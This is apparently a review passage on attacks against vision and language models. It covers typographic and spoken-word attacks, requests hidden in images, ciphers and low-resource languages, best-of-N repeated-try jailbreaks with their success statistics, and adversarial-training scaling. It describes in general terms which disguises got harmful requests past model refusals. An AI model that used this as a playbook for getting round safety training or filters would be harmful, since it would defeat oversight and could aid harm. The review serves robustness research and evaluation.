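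Plain noise now does fairly little damage unless it is heavy. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3, a recent language model that the researchers had connected to a vision encoder. Light noise had no measurable effect on its MMMU-Pro score. The most extreme noise cut the score from 62.7% to 41.3%, but a person would struggle at that level too. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, one strong kind of noise lowered MMBench scores by about 5 points for the Qwen models and about 13 for Gemma 3.

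Developers can reduce the remaining loss of accuracy by training models to handle noise. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), strong noise lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy on a set of questions about photographs from 61.9% to 57.4%. A version with a denoising exercise added to its training fell from 63.5% to 60.4%, a loss of 3.1 points instead of 4.5. Noise does much less harm in these tests than it did in 2017, when Google's service labelled a noisy airplane as a bird. But the comparison is loose, since the older service had to produce its own label and the newer models often choose from a short list.

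There is little evidence on the leading commercial models. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested models on diagrams from science and mathematics questions after blurring them, cropping them, lowering their contrast or rotating them by 5 to 20 degrees. On one set of chemistry questions, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.3% for GPT-4.1, from 58.0% to 53.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 58.5% to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. InternVL2.5-8B, a much older and smaller model, fell only from 85.1% to 84.0%.

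These results do not establish that Claude Opus 4.7 sees worse than InternVL, because its scores on undamaged pictures may be wrong. On a harder chemistry set it scored 0% with these, which is worse than guessing, and 13.6% after the researchers cut away part of each picture. Rehman and Shafique argue against an implementation error because repeated runs gave the same result, but a fault in how the answers were read would also recur. If the scores on undamaged pictures are wrong, the losses measured from them mean little. As of early December 2026, no comparable published test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 has been found, so it is unknown whether the newest models still lose accuracy when images are rotated or blurred.

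### A handwritten word beside an object

Typographic attacks are better documented, because one large set of photographs has been used to test both the original CLIP and much newer models. For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 different words, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian".

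Each photograph has two edited versions. In the cleaned version, the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note, leaving the object, the lighting and the note in place. In the synthetic version, they put the same word back in a printed font. Any difference in a model's response to a photograph and its cleaned version must therefore come from the writing.

One photograph shows a clock with a note that reads "taxi". CLIP and similar models do not write answers. They convert the picture and each candidate description into lists of numbers, and choose the description whose numbers point in the most similar direction (the highest cosine similarity). If d is the similarity for "taxi" minus the similarity for "clock", CLIP's usual formula for two options gives

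P(taxi) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100d))

In the example from Westerhoff and colleagues, the model gave "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. With this formula, d is only about 0.02. The word therefore only has to shift the model's representation of the picture slightly towards "taxi", and does not have to erase the clock from it.

Vision-language models instead answered a written question about what the picture showed, choosing between the object and the written word. The table shows how often selected models chose the object.

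| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7b | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13b | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34b | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4b | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12b | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27b | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
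| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The attack that made CLIP misidentify an object as an iPod in 2021 still worked on some photographs four years later, but far less often on the best models. If every lost correct answer counts as a success, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time against CLIP, 8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 3% against GPT-4o. Printed words had broadly similar effects on the vision-language models, which helps researchers because adding words by computer is much easier than photographing hundreds of sticky notes.

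A question with two possible answers is a good way to detect whether the word influences the model. Guessing would score 50%, so CLIP's 33.9% means that the writing drew it to the wrong answer. The order of the options doesn't explain the result, because the published version of *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) varied it at random. It also reports that fewer than 1% of replies failed to follow the answer format.

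Scores a little above 50% are harder to interpret. LLaVA 7b chose the wrong answer for about 42% of the photographs. The word may have caused every error, or the model may have answered at random for about 84% of the photographs and got half of those wrong. A model with a high score in the first column can tell a clock from a taxi, but it may not be able to name a clock unprompted.

The test also does not show how a model would describe the image if it could answer freely. It might answer "a clock with a note that says taxi", which would be correct. Offering "taxi" as an option may also make the model more likely to choose the written word than it would be in ordinary use. The percentages are best for comparing models on the same forced choice, and they do not predict how often a product will misidentify a labelled object.

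### Whether a larger model resists the word

The three LLaVA models in the table use the same vision encoder, the CLIP model in the first row, which on its own chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made no difference to accuracy, but going from 13 to 34 billion raised it from 58.0% to 84.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy fell by 6 points from the smallest model to the middle one, then rose by 30 points from the middle one to the largest.

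So size can help, but not steadily. Tests of only the two smaller models in either family would have suggested that it makes no difference. Westerhoff and colleagues think that a stronger language model can make up for a weak encoder. The encoder's output presumably still contains enough information about the clock for a good language model to recover it. Other differences between the models, such as their starting language models or their training, could also have produced the jumps. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

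Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models of the CLIP type, which have no large language model to correct the encoder, and found no noticeable relation between the number of parameters and the accuracy lost.

Two simple fixes also failed. Telling the model in the question not to fall for typographic attacks left its vulnerability largely unchanged. The researchers then trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder, which on its own had lost only 25 points to the handwritten words, compared with 65 for the original. The new model did no better on SCAM and did worse on other tests. This suggests that a more robust encoder doesn't automatically make the models that use it more robust, even though its weaknesses may carry over to them. But this was one preliminary experiment, and Westerhoff and colleagues cite other work in which an adversarially trained encoder did make LLaVA more robust.

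### What the training data contribute

Training data made a large difference even when the architecture stayed the same. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of one CLIP design, ViT-B-16, which the same open-source team had trained on different sets of captioned web images. Their accuracy with the handwritten words visible ranged from 68% to 92%. OpenAI's version of that design scored 39.7%.

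| Training collection | Examples seen in training | Accuracy with handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered by caption | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| DataComp, largest version | 13 billion | 68.4% |

The collection in the third row contains only pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model judged to match their captions. Such a model is likely to judge a picture a good match if the caption is written on it, so the filter may have selected examples that teach a new model to rely on writing. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter seems to pass on the weakness. If so, a vulnerability can spread from an old model to a new one that shares none of its parameters, because someone used the old model to choose the training data.

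The versions also differ in how much training they had, which complicates the comparison. According to the models' labels, the two most vulnerable versions in the table processed 13 and 34 billion examples during training, and the others 1 billion. Data must still matter, since accuracy varies by 20 points among the versions with 1 billion. But longer training may explain part of the full range by making a model better at reading.

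Other results in SCAM support that explanation. The least trained models identified only about 75% of the objects in the cleaned photographs, and adding the handwritten words barely lowered that figure, probably because the models could not read them. Encoders that divide a picture into smaller patches, and so capture finer detail, also tended to be more vulnerable. As with ciphers, the attack works only on a model that can read the text. GPT-4o's resistance is different, because GPT-4o can certainly read.

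### When the words give an answer or an instruction

GPT-4o resisted misleading labels, but not every kind of writing. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested six phrases in red text, some of which told the model how to answer. At least one of the six changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the pictures, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unlike a sticky note that says "taxi", which gives false information, a phrase that tells the model to answer "maybe" is an instruction, and GPT-4o may have recognised the picture correctly and followed the instruction anyway. This is arguably a failure to distinguish the user's instructions from words that appear in the picture, and better image recognition would not fix it.

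Misleading words can also be spoken. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added a spoken sentence to videos, overlaid text on the frames, or did both. For each video they picked a wrong answer at random and counted how often the model gave it. In the MMA-Bench benchmark, the model has to identify something it can see or hear from 49 possibilities, and the added words named the wrong object. The WorldSense benchmark has harder multiple-choice questions about what happens in a video, and there the added words stated that the wrong option was the answer.

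| Model | MMA-Bench, visual questions: speech / text / both | WorldSense: nothing added / speech / text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.3% / 50.3% / 83.1% | 17.7% / 60.6% / 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% / 2.6% / 2.6% | 9.5% / 43.4% / 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.2% / 1.5% / 1.2% | 10.0% / 32.2% / 41.0% |

The small Qwen model did very badly when misleading speech and text agreed with each other. The two Gemini models hardly ever named the wrong object in visual questions, but the combination misled Gemini 3.7 Flash on 17.7% of MMA-Bench's questions about sound. Both Gemini models were easy to mislead on WorldSense, where misleading speech cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy from 69.3% to 37.2%.

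A tester who used only MMA-Bench's visual questions could have concluded that the problem was almost solved in Gemini. The reason for the gap between MMA-Bench and WorldSense is uncertain because the benchmarks differ in several ways. WorldSense has harder questions with fewer options, and its added text explicitly labels one option as correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 97% of the visual MMA-Bench questions correctly without interference, so it was probably confident in most of its answers. Perhaps misleading text works mainly when a model is already uncertain, much as small shifts changed answers mainly for pictures a model was uncertain about.

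The meaning of the speech matters more than the disturbance it causes. Random noise and unrelated speech barely affected the answers on WorldSense, and reading out the full text of the wrong option worked better on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B than giving its letter. PandaGPT, an older model with little ability to process spoken language, was almost unaffected. Speech so quiet that listeners failed to notice it in 77% of ratings still raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rate of giving the chosen wrong answer from 18.3% to 21.9%.

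Chen and Ghadiyaram also had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B choose a robot's next task from ten, using two camera images and a spoken instruction. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice named a different task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. When matching text also appeared in one camera image, it did so in 140. No robot moved in these trials, but the result suggests that a robot that relies on camera images could act wrongly if it misread a sign.

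Training on attacked examples helped only a little. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to recognise sounds in videos with misleading speech added, and the attack success rate on WorldSense fell from 60.6% to 52.0%. Training on the same kind of videos without the misleading speech lowered it to 58.3%, and reminding the model to ignore instructions inside the video lowered it to 58.8%. The training task was quite different from WorldSense's questions, so the result shows how little protection carried over to a new task. A developer who trained on the task itself might do better.

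### Two texts in one picture

In all these attacks, the model reads the misleading words and gives them too much weight. A picture can also contain words that people read easily but models miss. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used a typeface that draws one message in thin, sharp outlines and a second message in the same place in soft shading. In one picture, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

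Ten people read the shaded message correctly in 96.3% of 300 pictures. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined message about as well as people did. None of them read more than 1% of the shaded messages, even when told that a second text was there and how to look for it. Some models then supplied a second text with little or no connection to the real one, so a user who asked for both messages might receive a confident but invented answer for one of them.

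When İncidelen and colleagues shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across, neither people nor models could make out the outlines, and the models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded messages. At full size, the sharp lines apparently dominate what the models extract from the picture. The experiment covers a single typeface and did not test the two layers separately at full size, so it does not show how models would handle a faint watermark or a stamp across a document. It does show that in 2026, models from three leading developers missed text that people could read with little trouble.

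## Experiments with requests written in code or shown as pictures

An attacker can disguise a harmful request by encoding it, translating it or sending it as a picture. Researchers usually test these disguises by counting harmful answers, so a model that cannot read the request looks as safe as one that refuses it.

### Typed requests and pictures of text

Researchers described text-as-image requests in 2023. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), a study for the networking and security company Cisco, Balakrishnan and Mendapara tested how well the trick now works. They sent 1,000 harmful requests to four models, first as typed text and then as pictures of black text on a white background. They used twelve font sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels, and also altered the 20-pixel version in ten ways, for example by rotating or blurring it.

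GPT-4o judged the replies. According to Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues in Cisco's own account of the study, a reply counted as a successful attack if it gave any information that could help with the harmful purpose, even if it also included a warning. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
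| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Picture, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Picture, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Picture, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 20 pixels, rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| 20 pixels, blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

On GPT-4o and Claude, the two better-guarded models, the picture did much worse than plain typing. A clear 20-pixel picture succeeded 22% as often as typed text on GPT-4o and 35% as often on Claude, compared with 87% on Mistral and 99% on Qwen. (The companion paper, *Reading Between the Pixels*, gives 22% for pictures on Claude, which matches the 10-pixel result rather than the 20-pixel one.)

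Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger safety filtering in GPT-4o and Claude. This is plausible, because success rates level off above about 10 pixels, where the models can apparently read the text. But the 1,000 requests came from an "attack-enhanced" collection, in which people had added wording meant to defeat refusal. That wording probably helps explain why typed requests worked so often, and it may be less persuasive in a picture. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not include the same requests without the added wording. It also did not test filters, so a picture could still help an attacker get past one that checks only typed text.

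### Rotation, blur and small print

Rotating or blurring the images mostly made these attacks less successful, although the same changes make models misjudge photographs. Even a 30-degree rotation roughly halved the success rate on Claude, Mistral and Qwen, while GPT-4o's fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%. Balakrishnan and Mendapara describe Claude as relatively stable under a 90-degree rotation, but their figures show the attack success rate falling from 16.4% to 9.2%, a 44% drop that is close to Mistral's 46%.

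This seems to be mainly because the models could no longer read the text. The researchers used two separate models to turn each picture and its typed text into lists of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. Across the font sizes, the success rate was lower when the distance was greater, on all four models (correlations from −0.71 to −0.93). This fits the explanation that the models could not read the text but does not prove it, since font size could also affect whether the models refuse.

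More direct evidence comes from 50 requests that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed as degraded pictures. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o failed to read the text in 35 of the 50 cases and refused in only 10. Under heavy blur, Claude returned an empty reply to 39 of the 50. But when the text was rotated by 90 degrees, 28 of GPT-4o's failures were refusals and 12 were reading failures, so it could still read many of the rotated requests and refused them.

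Clearer text sometimes made the attack less successful. Claude complied with 21.6% of the requests at 10 pixels but 16.4% at 20 pixels. With 1,000 requests, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps Claude recognised more of the requests as harmful when it could read them easily.

### Ciphers and Base64

Results for encoded requests vary even more between models. *aiXamine* includes a test of four kinds of cipher or encoding, and another of fixed jailbreaks that use manipulative instructions or role play. Each model got one try per request, with its provider's own filters left on. The paper reports the share of safe replies, so the table shows 100% minus that share. The paper uses the labels "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3" for the smaller models GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

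| Model | Unsafe replies, ciphers | Unsafe replies, instructions and role play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.6% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open models, resisted nearly all of the instructions and role play but were much weaker against ciphers, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

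The low rates at the bottom of the table are harder to explain. A model may have recognised the harm or failed to decode the text, and the cipher test cannot distinguish between the two because it contains no harmless requests. A provider's filter may also have blocked some requests.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) handles unreadable ciphers better, leaving out those results instead of counting them as refusals. None of its models could decode the letter-shifting cipher ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, could decode Base64. About 21% and 18% of their replies to 150 harmful requests, respectively, scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a fairly low bar.

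The lowest attack success rates on large commercial models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco put 7,826 harmful requests through six fixed disguises and sent them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Some disguises were encodings and ciphers, and others split up the request or wrapped it in role play. Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

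Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The panel rated only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. Cisco's judge accepted any useful detail, and this difference alone would make Franco's rates lower than Cisco's. The published figures combine all six disguises, so they don't include a separate rate for ciphers.

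Franco concludes that disguise alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. The evidence supports this for the two models tested, at least for single attempts. The conclusion does not hold for every model in use, because Gemma 4 gave unsafe replies to about a quarter of the requests in cipher.

### Languages with little training data

Translating a request also changes its form, and a model may understand the new language better than its safety training covers it. In a 2023 experiment, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The rate stayed below 15% for widely used languages.

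Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages now seems much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, translated 47 harmful requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They sent each request once to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, other researchers recorded a rate of 83% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5, using the larger collection these requests came from.

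*LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test used only 14 requests per language, so the gap of about three refusals between Yoruba and Igala could be chance. The gap of about eight between English and Igala is harder to explain that way.

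A reply that is not a refusal may still be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 requests into four low-resource languages and tried them on three small open models, which gave 150 combinations of request and model. A simple check that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes (96.0%). A stricter judge, which also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing, found 4 (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

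These models are much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may understand Yoruba well enough to give a useful answer. But the result means that refusal rates alone are not enough to judge how dangerous translation is.

Scarce training data also can't explain every difference between languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents in longer conversations in seven languages and found no clear differences for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, even though French training text is plentiful.

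In longer conversations, Marx and Dunaiski found that English worked better than any of the four translations. Success rates rose when native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, which Marx and Dunaiski take as evidence that translation quality is the critical factor. I find this unconvincing, because human testers also raised the rate by 15 percentage points in English, where there was no translation to improve, and by only 13 points in isiZulu. Much of the improvement in every language may have come from the testers' ability to adapt to the model's replies.

 

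### How repeated attempts add up

All the rates so far come from one or a few tries at each request. An attacker can keep trying, and odd spellings suit this because a sentence can be scrambled in so many ways. Models can often read the result. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that many models still performed well when the letters of nearly every word were shuffled.

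Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of 90 tries will work, even though the model is no weaker on the last try than on the first.

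Some requests in a test set are usually much harder to get answered than others. If half have p = 0.001 and half have p = 0.00001, the average is 0.000505. The table compares this mixed set with a uniform one, in which every request has p = 0.000505.

| Tries per request | Easier half broken | Harder half broken | Mixed set broken | Uniform set broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
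| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

With one try per request, the two sets have the same expected success rate. With 10,000 tries, the uniform set is almost completely broken, while nearly half of the mixed set is intact. By then the attacker has broken the easier requests, and the average chance of success is little help in predicting results on the rest.

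### Why the curves resemble power laws

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models of 2024 answered most harmful requests if an attacker kept trying random variations of them. After 10,000 tries, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests still unbroken fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in tries divided it by about the same factor. This is puzzling because, if every try at a given request has the same independent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially, which is much faster.

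*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the pattern to how requests vary in difficulty, measured by p, the chance that a request breaks on a single try. After N tries, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken, and most with p well below 1/N have not. Ten times as many tries lowers that boundary by a factor of ten. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unbroken share after many tries is proportional to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries halves the unbroken share.

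In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b equals 1. The average of (1 − p)^N is then exactly 1/(N + 1), which means 10% of the requests remain unbroken after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every request had p = 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after nine tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of tries, and for most models the distribution of p had the long tail of very hard requests that a power law requires. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

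The power law may be only an approximation even where it seems to fit. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that b drifts upwards as the number of tries grows. Extending a straight line from the first hundred tries would therefore underestimate how many requests eventually succeed. Most of these experiments added noise to the models' internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker could not do, but a smaller test with altered characters showed the same pattern.

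### Retests with odd spellings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, repeated the best-of-N attack with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. They tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times on three small open models without added defences.

| Model | Success per try | Requests broken within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 92% |
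| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 62% |

These results show how differences between requests limit what repeated tries can achieve. If every request had a 4.3% chance of breaking per try on Gemma, 100 tries would break about 99% of them, but the attack broke only 62%. When the researchers added a defence that had each model check the request before answering, the same attack broke at most 3% of requests on any of the three models.

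The retest confirms that the mechanism still works on three small, undefended models, but these date from 2024, like the models in the original study. It does not show how often trying 10,000 unusual spellings would get a request past a leading model of 2026.

### Why one-try and many-try rates cannot be compared

A one-try rate measures the average chance of success, while a many-try rate depends mostly on how many requests have a chance well above zero. Which of two models looks safer can therefore depend on the number of tries. Suppose one model answers 10% of harmful requests half the time and never answers the rest, while another answers every harmful request 2% of the time. With one try, the success rate is 5% for the first model and 2% for the second. With 100 tries, it is 10% for the first and 87% for the second.

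Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect on Llama 2. They varied how randomly the model chose its words, and the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. The success rate within 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Repeating a harmful request can work even without disguising it. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests in their original wording. With one reply per request, none succeeded according to their stricter judge. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once. Researchers who test a jailbreak with many tries therefore need to compare it with the plain request repeated just as often. Otherwise, they may credit the jailbreak with successes that came from repetition.

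The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the same formula gives a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 tries. Some of the successes on repeated plain requests may be such errors, since the replies included incoherent and unrelated text.

The formula also holds only if the tries differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that in one part of their first experiment they had sent identical prompts to a model with random sampling turned off, so 100 tries amounted to one try repeated. They had to rerun the whole experiment.

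Reports that give both kinds of rate are more useful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to trigger 37 harmful behaviours by hiding instructions in material that AI agents would read. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they produced 13 of the 37 behaviours, or 35%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and they produced all 37 behaviours. The contestants could learn from their failures, so their attempts were not independent, and the formula cannot convert one figure into the other.

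The same problem limits what we can infer about a persistent attacker from Franco's 0.17% success rate for disguised requests on Claude Opus 4.8. If every attempt had exactly that chance of success, 1,000 independent tries per request would break 82% of requests. But if the only requests that could ever break were those behind the 80 successes, the share broken would stay at about 1% no matter how many times the attacker tried.

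## Experiments on model size, adversarial training and thinking time

Released models differ in many ways at once, so some researchers vary one resource at a time, such as the number of parameters, the amount of training on adversarial inputs, or the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. This requires many versions of a model, so most of these experiments use small models.

### Size without safety training

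An unusually broad study by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the models differ mainly in size. Qwen2.5 is more capable, but its developers have published less about its training.

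The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its final layer with one that chooses between two labels, and then trained it on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. Two were ordinary language problems, spotting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. In another two, the model read a pair of conversations with an AI assistant and picked the one in which the assistant was more helpful, or more harmless. The last two were simple comparisons, checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer.

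Classification made the results easier to interpret because an attack either flips a correct label or fails to, so nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is. Very small models can also do these tasks, which matters because researchers can learn little about a model's robustness from its mistakes under attack if it cannot do the task at all. The smallest Pythia model labelled at least 98% of unattacked emails correctly. In a separate test of refusing harmful requests, only the Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 billion parameters or more scored above 90% before any attack.

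All three attacks inserted a short run of tokens into the text, usually at the end. A person would still recognise a spam email with ten meaningless tokens at the end as spam. RandomToken, the simplest attack, tried random tokens until some worked or the budget ran out. BEAST built its string piece by piece, keeping the most promising candidates, and didn't need access to the model's internals. GCG, the strongest, used those internals to calculate which tokens to swap.

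Larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, its success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, greater size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

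Part of this unevenness is random. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the project, compared copies of the same Pythia models saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining and found that their robustness differed considerably. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Comparing only two or three sizes can therefore mislead, and this may apply to the jumps between LLaVA models in SCAM.

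When Howe and colleagues sent harmful requests to the Qwen2.5 chat models, the models were steadily harder to attack as size increased. These models had already gone through safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones learned more from it.

### Training on attacked examples

To test that idea, Howe and colleagues gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 correctly labeled examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

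Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, but more compute. Processing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations in a model with N parameters, and the learning step takes about 4N more, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If a model is ten times larger and needs half as many rounds of the same length, its adversarial training takes about five times as much compute. The larger model may still be the better choice when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them by hand.

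The researchers usually reported an attack's compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the target model. A Pythia model with twice the parameters takes twice as much compute both to pretrain and to query, so this fraction can be compared across model sizes. Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task using one millionth of pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

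*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the public data from this study, using a method fixed in advance. For Pythia, the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is model size. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training (95% interval: about 2.6 to 6). Its pretraining used ten times as much compute, so adversarial training took a smaller share of the total compute. However, the training recipe also varied with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to five for the largest, so size may not explain the whole trend.

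### Attacks the training did not include

Developers rarely know which attack will come next. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG, models of every size also became more resistant to the weaker BEAST attack. The researchers then moved the GCG string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the start of the text, although the researchers ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

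Training on a weak attack gave less consistent results. Training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against small models from over 95% to under 75%, but helped larger models less. The 2024 account had reported that only the larger models benefited, so it is still unclear how model size affects this kind of transfer.

The failure at the start of the text is more relevant to why old tricks keep working. Only the position of the gibberish changed, while the attack method, the task and the kind of gibberish stayed the same. That is a much smaller change than switching from plain English to a cipher, yet it defeated the training at every model size tested.

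### How attackers can lead while the trend favours defenders

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For each classifier they took the compute D spent on adversarial training and estimated the compute A that an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. The relationship was roughly

A = c × D^s

where c is a constant for each model and s is the slope of the line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Every slope was below 1. Doubling the defence therefore less than doubled the cost of attack, so if both sides doubled their spending, the attacker succeeded more often. The slopes were even worse for defenders when the attack differed from the one in training.

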